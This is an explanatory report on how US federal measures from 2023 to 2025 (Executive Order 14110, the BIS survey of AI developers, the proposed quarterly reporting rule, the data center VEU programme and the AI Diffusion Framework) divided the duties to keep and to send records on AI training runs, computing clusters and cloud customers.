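# Who Held the Records: What US Compute Reporting Rules of 2023 to 2025 Made Companies Keep and Send to Government

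## The records at issue and how to tell who holds them

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government issued or proposed six measures that would produce records of who owns the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, where the chips are, who rents them, and what the largest training jobs involve. Five came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. The other was the presidential order behind much of BIS's work.

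All six measures would have made computing more visible to the government. A company may keep records that officials can ask to see, or it may send the information to the government, which then has its own copy. Depending on the measure, custody, meaning physical possession of the records, lay with the company, the government, both, or a middleman.

### What large-scale computing leaves on file

In its proposal for regular reports on AI development (Federal Register, 2024), BIS used the term "training run" for any computation that teaches an AI model from data. The definition covers later fine-tuning as well as the first and most expensive stage. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips in a computing cluster, a set of machines joined by networking fast enough for them to share one run.

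A developer without a cluster can rent one from a cloud provider. The relevant service is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs its own software on it. Some customers are resellers, who buy capacity to sell to others. A single run can therefore involve a chip owner, a cloud provider, a reseller and a model developer, though sometimes one company fills all these roles.

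The chip owner has the simplest record, an inventory of how many chips it has, of which type and in which building. Most owners would keep one for accounting and maintenance even if no regulator asked. The seller knows where it shipped the chips, though not necessarily where they went next. Regulators need inventories to apply some limits. In 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for one class of approved company that capped the share of its AI computing power it could install outside the United States. Checking that cap requires counting chips by country on a given date.

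It is harder to identify a single holder for the size of a training run, counted in arithmetic operations. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can calculate the maximum number of operations from that. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. They can perform at most 10^4 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The true figure is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent use, it is about 10^25. The developer can get the true figure from its own logs, but the provider cannot tell from the rental record alone whether the chips were used to train one model, train five, or answer users' questions with a finished model.

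The company that opens a customer's account holds the identity records, which may contain little. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the public what cloud providers collect from new customers. Commenters replied that providers collect no uniform set of data but normally require an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on identifying cloud customers. Those details are enough to bill a customer but may not establish who the customer is. When a foreign reseller, meaning a non-US person, buys US cloud capacity and sells it on, the US provider's customer is the reseller, and BIS warned that resellers "might not track identity".

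Records of security measures are split between the data center's operator and the model's developer. The operator knows about the guards, locks and network defences, while the developer knows which of its staff can copy the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Safety-test results normally stay with the developer, since a cloud provider has no ordinary business reason to see them. These results include the findings of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

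### BIS and the legal force of its documents

BIS does two kinds of work that bear on these records. It administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), including advanced AI chips. It also surveys industries that matter to national defence, using section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. These surveys usually ask about topics such as employment, supply chains and research spending. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS's announcement of its plan for regular AI reports, Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the plan as an extension of that survey work.

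How far a company must obey a document depends on the kind of document. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and it usually doesn't bind companies until an agency acts on it using powers granted by Congress. That can take years. In January 2021, the president ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The department asked for preliminary comments that September and published its proposal in January 2024.

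A proposed rule is a draft on which an agency invites comment. It binds nobody, though it can look like law: the 2024 proposal for regular AI reports contains numbered paragraphs, filing dates and the email address to which companies would write. A final rule is the agency's finished text, normally issued after it has considered the comments. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect this way on the day it was published, 19 November 2026, with 60 days for comment to follow.

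Even a rule that has taken effect may not be enforced. BIS's AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and some model weights, was an interim final rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies generally had to comply from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release on 13 May that it planned to rescind the framework, and BIS said it would not enforce it.

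The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the non-enforcement policy, announced in a press release, did not formally rescind the framework. In July 2026 the government's online code of regulations, in the eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, still listed the guidelines for approved data centers to which the framework refers. Companies had to judge how much risk to take with such provisions. The uncertainty lasted eighteen months, until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the framework. BIS kept some parts, including a licence exception for companies that make advanced computing equipment, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

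| Date | Measure | Kind of document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on AI | Executive order | Bound federal agencies until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 26 January 2024 | Survey of companies developing large AI models | Mandatory survey under the DPA | Binding on the companies surveyed; BIS collected information |
| 29 January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and reports on their training runs | Proposed rule | None as a proposal |
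| 11 September 2024 | Quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters | Proposed rule | None as a proposal |
| 2 October 2024 | Data Center Validated End User (VEU) status | Final rule | In force on issue; status after November 2026 uncertain |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | Interim final rule | In effect from 13 January 2025, never enforced, mostly rescinded on 19 November 2026 |

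The January 2024 survey needed no new regulation because BIS could use its existing survey powers. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. That is the 2023 order's term for large general models that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks.

The October 2024 entry is the least settled. A validated end user is a buyer the US government has approved in advance, so sellers can ship controlled goods to it without a licence for each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended that status to data centers abroad, and the January 2025 framework then reworked it. Michael Gayed, who writes an investor newsletter, reports that the November 2026 rule also removed the data center programme from the regulations (Gayed (2026), in *Commerce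 Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). BIS's own summary of the rule mentions only the rescission of the 2025 framework. It is therefore unclear whether the October 2024 version of the programme survives.

### Five questions to put to a rule

A rule's title doesn't reliably show who holds the records, because one document often contains both "reporting" and "recordkeeping" provisions. A reader can tell the two apart by asking five questions.

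1. What triggers the duty? It may be an event, such as the purchase of a cluster or the start of a training run, or a standing condition, such as approval as a validated end user. The answer also depends on who the company is. The September 2024 proposal, for instance, covers US companies and their foreign branches, along with individuals who are citizens, permanent residents or simply located in the United States.

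2. What must the company create? Some duties concern information that a business has anyway. Others oblige it to write down something it would never have recorded. BIS made the difference plain in its proposal on cloud customers: if a reseller does not track who its customers are, investigators have trouble identifying them even when they can compel the reseller to hand over its files.

3. What must someone retain, who must do it, and for how long? To retain a record is to keep it in the company's own files for a set period, without sending it anywhere. The duty may fall on a cloud provider, an exporter or a foreign data center, and the answer decides whose files an investigator would have to search.

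4. What must the company send, when, and in what form? To report is to send information to the government on a schedule or after a triggering event. The contents matter as much as the timing. A short email announcing a planned training run and a full set of safety-test results are both reports, but they leave the government holding very different things.

5. What may officials inspect? Inspection is government review of records that stay with the company, on request or on site. Officials may learn a great deal from a file without taking custody of it.

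### Why keeping and sending are separate duties

Banking is a familiar example of how one customer can lead to a retained record, a report and an inspection, each under a different duty. When a customer opens an account, a US bank checks the person's identity and keeps the identifying details on file, but it does not send every new customer's file to the government. If the bank later notices transactions that suggest money laundering, it must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury. Bank examiners can also visit to inspect the customer files, which stay at the bank. Cloud regulation borrowed some of this vocabulary, and BIS described its proposed identity checks as a "know-your-customer program".

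The DPA draws the same distinctions. It authorises the president to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" and, separately, to inspect books and premises. An agency relying on the statute may use one of these powers without using the others.

BIS combined duties to keep records and duties to send them in different ways. Under the licence exception that survived the November 2026 rescission, exporters must be able to account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and must update the count at least every six months. The paragraph that imposes this duty, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy of the framework, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), does not require them to send the count to anyone. Before a first shipment under a neighbouring exception, now rescinded, the exporter had to obtain a signed certification from certain large buyers and email it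 to BIS. Both the exporter and the government then held the certification.

The September 2024 proposal would make companies notify BIS and answer follow-up questions, but its draft text sets no period for keeping the underlying files. The January 2024 cloud proposal would make providers both keep records and report. They would keep identity records for foreign customers in general, and report to the government only when a foreign customer's training run met certain conditions.

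A rule can also impose neither duty, or an activity can fall outside a set of rules altogether. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporting chips could bring recordkeeping duties under the EAR, but on that reading, renting out the same chips by the hour did not.

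Whether companies must keep records or report them affects what the government can find out. Retained records are useful mainly to officials who already know which company to ask. BIS wanted regular reports partly to learn how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models or had the hardware to do so, and it could hardly learn that by opening one company's files whenever it had a reason to. But reporting gathers many companies' secrets in one place. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it.

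## The 2023 executive order and the January 2024 survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and secure development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters, and to propose rules under which cloud providers would report on foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed developers in January 2024. It is the only known collection under the order.

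### What developers and cluster owners had to send

Section 4.2(a) gave the department 90 days to start requiring the information. As the Federal Register (2023) printed the order, section 4.2(a)(i) concerned companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. They would have to provide "information, reports, or records" to the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

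- training under way or planned, including the physical and cyber protections around it
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

The order left standards for red-teaming to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency. Until NIST issued guidance, developers were to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not require developers to run these tests.

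When BIS restated the list in its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, it added "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. BIS attributed this item to section 4.2(a)(i) as well, but the order's text does not include it. The addition matters to a company working out what it must hand over, because "other information" has no obvious limit.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) covered more parties but required less information from them. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if the owner did not train models. The clause did not mention the owner's tenants or logs of what they ran.

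Section 4.2(b) required the department to define which models and clusters were large enough to be reported, and set interim thresholds. The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data center, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

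A cluster of that size running at full speed would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general limit for models. At 40 percent use it would take about 29 days. The earlier example's 10,000-chip cluster has a tenth of the capacity, so its 30-day run stays below the general limit even at full speed, but a model trained on DNA sequences could pass the biological limit on the same chips in under three hours. Under the single-site condition, a company that split its machines between two data centers, with each half below the limit, had no cluster to report.

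BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the general limit exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Developers would therefore mostly have been reporting plans in the order's first year.

### Sending without a duty to keep

Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to retain anything. It mentioned "records" only as one of the things a developer had to provide, and the order set no retention period. Under that section, a developer could send its red-team results to the government and delete its own copy, though in practice an ongoing duty to report gives a company good reason to keep its files.

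The order mentioned record-keeping only in its provisions on cloud computing. Section 4.2(c) gave "additional record-keeping obligations" as one purpose of the new cloud rules, but the rule it ordered within 90 days was about reporting. It would require US providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, and to pass on similar reports from their foreign resellers.

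Section 4.2(d) told the department to propose further regulations within 180 days, on identity checks by foreign resellers. It listed records that resellers "must securely maintain": each foreign customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email and telephone details, and the IP addresses used to access the account, with dates and times. The order did not say how long resellers would have to keep these records. The list did not yet bind any reseller, because the regulations still had to be proposed.

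| Clause | Who would owe the duty | Subject | Keep or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)(i) | Developers of potential dual-use foundation models | Training, model weights, security, red-team results | Send, on an ongoing basis |
| 4.2(a)(ii) | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster | Existence, location, computing power | Send |
| 4.2(c) | US cloud providers, with reports from foreign resellers | Foreign customers' large training runs | Send, if the department made a rule |
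| 4.2(d) | Foreign resellers | Customers' identity, payment, contact details and access | Keep, if the department made a rule |

### Which Defense Production Act powers BIS used

The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for national emergencies of foreign origin, for its cloud provisions, and on the Defense Production Act for its provisions on developers and cluster owners. Section 705(a) of the Defense Production Act applies to "any person" and allows the government to require reports and record-keeping, make inspections, and take sworn testimony. Before using these powers, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The president had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

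The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the power to demand information. Its general survey regulations, which it reproduces for survey recipients, repeat the statute's words on keeping records and inspecting premises, but the duty they place on recipients is to submit "a complete and adequate response" by the deadline. They set no period for keeping the answers or the working papers behind them. BIS's published accounts of the AI survey mention no inspections or sworn testimony.

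A company must give BIS specific figures where BIS asks for them, rather than aggregates, even if it has a confidentiality agreement with a customer. If a company fails to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would mean little to a large AI developer, so the main pressure to comply comes from the court order and the threat of prison.

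If officials demand a company's documents, section 705(b) lets the company supply copies certified under oath and leave the originals where it usually keeps them. The company and the government then both hold the record.

### The survey of 26 January 2024

BIS issued its survey on a Friday, two days before the order's deadline. That day Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information, according to Wired's report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The following Monday, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said that the administration had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report, and that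 they must report large clusters too.

Raimondo and the White House made this sound like a standing duty, but in its September 2024 press release the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey". Under the quarterly scheme that BIS proposed that month, companies that had answered in full would report only what had changed since. That suggests the survey covered a single point in time, and that no rule required a company that began another large run in, say, May 2024 to update its answers. Outsiders had trouble following this. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a law-firm note on the September proposal, still had to infer that the White House's January statement had referred to the survey.

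BIS has described the survey's recipients as developers, or would-be developers, of potential dual-use foundation models, but it hasn't named them or said how many there were. The closest figure is its September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the size limits for models and clusters. That isn't a count of recipients, because they included companies still at the planning stage. BIS's description also leaves out some companies the order covered, so a cloud company that rented out a huge cluster but developed no models of its own may never have received the survey.

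The questionnaire does not appear to be public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", so the questions presumably covered the same subjects as the order. A 2025 BIS paperwork filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, gives some idea of the questionnaire's format. BIS surveys are typically spreadsheets with drop-down menus, tick boxes and few open-ended questions. They usually ask for three years of past data and a one-year forecast, and take a company about 11 hours to complete.

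That format may suit questions about employment better than questions about red-teaming. In its comment on the September proposal, the trade association SIIA (2024) asked BIS to let companies give more open-ended, explanatory answers to certain questions and to set a consistent way of counting training operations. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, agreed on principles for counting them only after BIS issued the survey, so two companies answering in early 2024 could have counted similar runs differently. For example, if both companies' chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, a company that counted the maximum would report two and a half times as many operations as one that counted actual operations.

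The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, stated that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. It named no company, model or cluster. BIS had reported no findings in its press release or proposal the month before.

The 2025 filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among BIS's recent surveys. This is very probably the January 2024 survey, though the filing gives no date, recipients or results. BIS normally completes a report 12 to 18 months after an agency asks for a survey, and it publishes only aggregated data. With so few companies in the field, even aggregate figures could reveal one developer's plans.

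The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the reporting requirements, sued for records of how the Commerce Department and NIST were carrying out the order (*AFPF v. Dept of Commerce*, 2024). It had requested the records in November 2023, before the survey existed, so the suit sought the government's reasons and preparations rather than the companies' answers.

### The dispute over using a defence statute

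The choice of statute drew objections in Congress. Remarks at a House hearing a few weeks after the order described the president as invoking "extraordinary emergency powers". At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued to Raimondo that Congress meant the act for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defence depends on AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) gives the exchange.

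The foundation added that the act exists to raise production when critical defence goods run short. It argued that AI was not in short supply, that reports on safety tests would not increase the supply, and that if BIS lacked the tools to oversee AI, only Congress could provide them. The administration's own explanations gave this argument some support, because they described the aim of a product-safety law, which the DPA is not. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that agencies wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*.

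BIS made a better case in its September 2024 proposal than Raimondo had made at the hearing. BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to improve their equipment, and that dual-use foundation models could improve it further. The government therefore needs to know how many US companies can build such models. It needs test results because an unreliable model could kill people if built into a weapon, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate the model. Red-team results also show what an adversary could do with a similar model. On this reasoning, each subject in section 4.2(a)(i) has a defence purpose, even if officials also cared about public safety.

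The statute's wording also favours the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 705(a) requires neither a war nor a shortage, and the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and space. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. BIS has used section 705 to ask about products far from munitions, including how far US supply chains depend on older types of chip made by companies based in China.

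The government therefore had the stronger argument for a single survey, but its position was less secure on the order's requirement to provide information "on an ongoing basis". A permanent duty to disclose safety tests looks more like regulating a product than studying an industry. BIS could answer that section 705(a) "includes" industry studies without being limited to them, and that it separately authorises any reports "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. That answer would have been harder to defend for the proposed quarterly rule than for the survey, but the order ended before BIS finished the rule.

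### What ended on 20 January 2025

President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's instructions to the Commerce Department to require continuing reports, keep the size limits up to date and propose the cloud rules in sections 4.2(c) and (d). Identity checks on cloud customers had a separate basis in the January 2021 order.

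Companies lost few duties when the order was rescinded because few had taken effect. BIS had issued the survey a year earlier, and the duty to answer it came from the DPA and BIS's survey regulations. The quarterly reports were still a proposal. The rescission did not repeal section 705 of the DPA or the survey regulations, so BIS could survey AI developers again as long as Congress kept the act in force. In 2025, BIS applied to extend its general clearance for such surveys. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

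The government already had the companies' replies when the order ended. Section 705(d) protects information "obtained under this section", so the confidentiality of the replies did not depend on the order. In its 2025 filing, BIS still listed the frontier AI assessment among the surveys it had conducted, but did not say whether it had completed a report, which other agencies had seen the replies, or whether it still had them.

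## The proposed quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters

On 11 September 2024, while the executive order was still in force, BIS proposed to follow its one-off survey with regular reports. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs BIS's industry surveys. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, pointed out that under the existing rules a company had to report under Part 702 only after BIS sent it a survey. Section 702.7 would have required a company to determine for itself whether it had crossed a threshold and, if so, to notify BIS without being asked.

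### Who would have had to file

The draft in the Federal Register put the reporting duty on any "covered U.S. person". The term included US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and individuals located in the United States. Universities, research centers and other non-profit bodies counted too.

Winston & Strawn noticed that the definition left out subsidiaries. A branch is part of its parent company, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under local law. A US developer that trained a large model through its Dublin branch would therefore have had to report the run. If it had used an Irish subsidiary instead, the subsidiary would have fallen outside the definition. BIS could have argued that the parent was itself conducting the run, but the draft did not settle the point.

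The draft also left unclear whether it covered a foreign developer's US office. The law firm read the definition as covering entities located in the United States, but the draft put the word "individual" in brackets after "person". Read literally, the definition covered everyone who worked in the office but not the foreign company that employed them.

### What would trigger a notice

A covered person would have had to file if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster. It would also have had to file if it planned to do either within six months. A cluster would have counted as large if its theoretical maximum speed for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its networking was faster than 300 gigabits per second.

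BIS kept the executive order's two large compute thresholds but changed some of the conditions attached to them. It tripled the networking speed threshold and left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey. It also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Under the draft, machines belonged to one cluster if they were "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C are in the same cluster. But the links had to be "data center networking", and a company could have argued that a long-distance cable between two sites did not qualify.

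The proposed reporting trigger for training runs applied to any AI model. BIS's explanation of the proposal mentions runs that train dual-use foundation models, but the draft text does not limit the trigger to those models, so a developer would also have had to give notice of a sufficiently large weather model.

The draft rule counted fine-tuning as training but did not explain whether to add its operations to those of the original run, so it was hard to tell where one run ended and the next began. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total exceeds the reporting threshold, though neither amount does on its own. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA called the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies need not report.

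Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS's draft counted each such step as two operations, in line with industry convention. A company that counted it as one would have reported half as much computing as a competitor doing identical work.

### The thresholds in chips

Nvidia's H100, a common chip in large clusters at the time, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The cluster threshold therefore works out at:

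10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

Chipmakers also advertise a rate about twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros, a technique called sparsity. The draft excluded sparsity.

The draft did not specify the precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations lowers the threshold to roughly 50,500 chips. The owner of 70,000 H100s would have been under the threshold at 16 bits, with 6.9 × 10^19 operations per second, but over it at 8 bits, with 1.4 × 10^20. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the higher figure. Because the maximum had to be one "for AI training", an owner whose customers trained only at 16 bits could have argued for the lower figure, though a cautious owner would have filed anyway.

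A cluster can fall below its own threshold and still produce a reportable run. At 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s come in just under the line. If they run at 40 percent of their maximum, they reach 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A third as many chips would need about 88 days, which is still less than a quarter of a year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made a similar calculation about the order's definition of a cluster. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better limit, because that is, to the nearest order of magnitude, the speed needed to finish a 10^26-operation run in one quarter. The change would have mattered most for owners who rent out their chips,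 because a developer would have had to report the run in any case.

Others objected to using computing power as the trigger at all. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, argued that a model trained with less computing power could perform better and pose more risk than a larger one. It wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance, and noted that draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute at NIST already recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities. This is a fair criticism of 10^26 operations as a measure of danger. But a rule that requires notice six months ahead needs a trigger that developers can assess in advance. They have to budget computing power before training, but cannot know how well a model performs until they have trained at least part of it. BIS could still have added a performance test for finished models.

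### From the notice to the answers

The notice itself would have been a short email identifying the activity. The detail would have come later, in answers to BIS's questions.

| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Company emails its notice | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| BIS sends questions | None |
| Company answers | 30 calendar days after receiving the questions |
| Company completes a notice or answer that BIS found incomplete | 14 calendar days after BIS tells it so |
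| Company answers requests for clarification | 7 calendar days, or longer if BIS agrees |
| Company with no reportable activity says so by email | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after a notice |

The draft required developers to notify BIS but not to wait for its approval, so BIS could still have been asking about a planned model after the developer had trained it. Suppose a developer decided in March to begin a run on 1 June. It would have had to report the run by 15 April, along with anything else it planned to do before 15 October. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May. If BIS had found a gap on 10 June, the developer would have had until 24 June to fill it. On 100,000 H100s, the run would have finished around 30 June. If BIS had then asked for clarification on 1 July, the developer would have had until 8 July to reply.

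A fast run could also have begun and ended between two filing dates. BIS explained that companies would report activities from the past quarter and those planned for the next six months, but the draft paragraph on the notice's contents mentions only planned activities. A developer that first planned a run on 16 April and finished it by early July would have had to file in July because it had engaged in a reportable activity, but that paragraph did not specify what to report about the finished run.

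Several groups wanted BIS to learn of some events before the next quarterly report. The Future of Life Institute proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen dual-use capabilities. Palisade Research proposed five days for major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS be able to request reports between quarters.

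Trade associations wanted to report less often than quarterly. CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association also favoured one or two reports a year (*RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued for annual reports only (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

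Two reports a year would have worked, because each notice covered the following six months. With one report a year, BIS would have had no advance notice of runs planned for the other six months unless it also lengthened the period each notice covered.

### Seven quarters of nothing to report

After giving notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that on each of the next seven quarterly dates. A developer that conducted one large run and gave notice on 15 April 2025 would have sent eight emails, the last on 15 January 2027. After that, it would not have had to write again until it had new activity to report.

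The draft worked well enough for training runs, which end, but was less clear about clusters, which keep operating. Its trigger was "coming into possession" of a cluster, which happens once, so an owner might have confirmed in the following quarter that it had no reportable activity even though its 120,000 chips were still running. BIS's explanation suggests otherwise, since it said companies would continue to report for as long as they met the requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed.

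CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce all asked BIS to clarify this. CCIA proposed that an owner who had already reported a cluster should only have to affirm that it was still in operation. This would have taken owners little effort and given BIS a current list of clusters instead of a list of past purchases.

### What BIS would ask

The company would have learned the questions, and the format for its answers, only after it had sent its notice. The draft required BIS to ask about at least four topics. Three came from the executive order: training and its protections, the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. BIS added the fourth, an open-ended category of "other information".

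These topics do not include a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order had required the department to collect both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum. But an owner that rented out chips and developed no models would have had little to report on the first three topics, and the draft did not specify what it should prepare instead.

SIIA's comment gives some idea of the questions BIS had in mind. The association recommended changes to "the survey", which suggest that the January 2024 questionnaire had asked for scores on general performance benchmarks, when a company would pause development, and what part outside evaluators played in its decisions. SIIA thought some of these questions were misconceived. It argued that outside evaluators usually cannot judge whether a model is fit for release overall, and that asking whether a company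 has the right safeguards is often more useful than asking whether it would pause. It also wanted companies to be able to explain that some safeguards belong in the application built on a model rather than in the model itself.

The Center for Data Innovation objected to the question about ownership of model weights. It argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner, and that volunteers working across borders could not easily track who possesses a model or how securely they hold it. The threshold would have exempted most such projects, since informal volunteer groups rarely have access to tens of thousands of chips. But the question would still be odd for a large company that publishes its weights, because anyone may possess them after publication.

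### Reports without a duty to keep the evidence

Under the draft, BIS would have held the notices, the answers and any corrections, while companies would have decided which of the underlying logs, contracts and test data to keep. BIS quoted the Defense Production Act's recordkeeping power when explaining its authority, but the draft's section 702.7 did not require companies to keep records. The existing regulations, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 702*, set no retention period either.

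This would have made it difficult to check a report later. Suppose a developer told BIS in 2025 that a run had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and in 2027 an official suspected that the true figure was three times higher. To find out, the official would have needed to know how many chips the developer had used, for how long and how efficiently. If the developer had deleted its logs after answering BIS's questions, it would not have broken section 702.7, and BIS could have used its inspection power only on the files that were left. A cloud provider's bills might have established the maximum number of operations, but not the number performed.

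The difficulty would have been greater for a run just below the threshold. A developer that assumed its chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum might have calculated 9 × 10^25 operations and sent no notice. If the chips had actually run at 45 percent, the total would have been just over the 10^26 threshold, but BIS would have had no report to question, and the developer would have had no duty to keep the logs that showed the mistake.

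Test results raise the same problem, because a summary can leave out the most important ones. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of 100 biologists who test how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. On average they find that it makes the task 10 percent easier, but ten find a 20 percent gain and another ten find none. For this kind of danger, the highest results matter more than the average. If a company reported only the average and then deleted the individual results, nobody could recover them.

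The institute wanted companies to also send the government the raw inputs and outputs of red-team tests, including unusual results, and anonymous profiles of the testers that described their expertise and conflicts of interest. If a company could not share the raw data, the institute wanted it to report at least the range and distribution of the results.

The Future of Life Institute also proposed ways to check reports against other sources. BIS would keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States. Chipmakers would report large sales and the identity of the buyers, data centers would report how many chips of each type they had, and developers would report which hardware they had used. If a developer reported a small run on a cluster that the registry listed as huge, BIS would have reason to ask why. Later, the chips would help confirm their own location. A server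 at a known place would send a chip a signal, and the time the reply took would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

A registry would have worked well for finding unreported clusters but less well for measuring a training run, because it would have shown which chips a company owned, not what they had computed.

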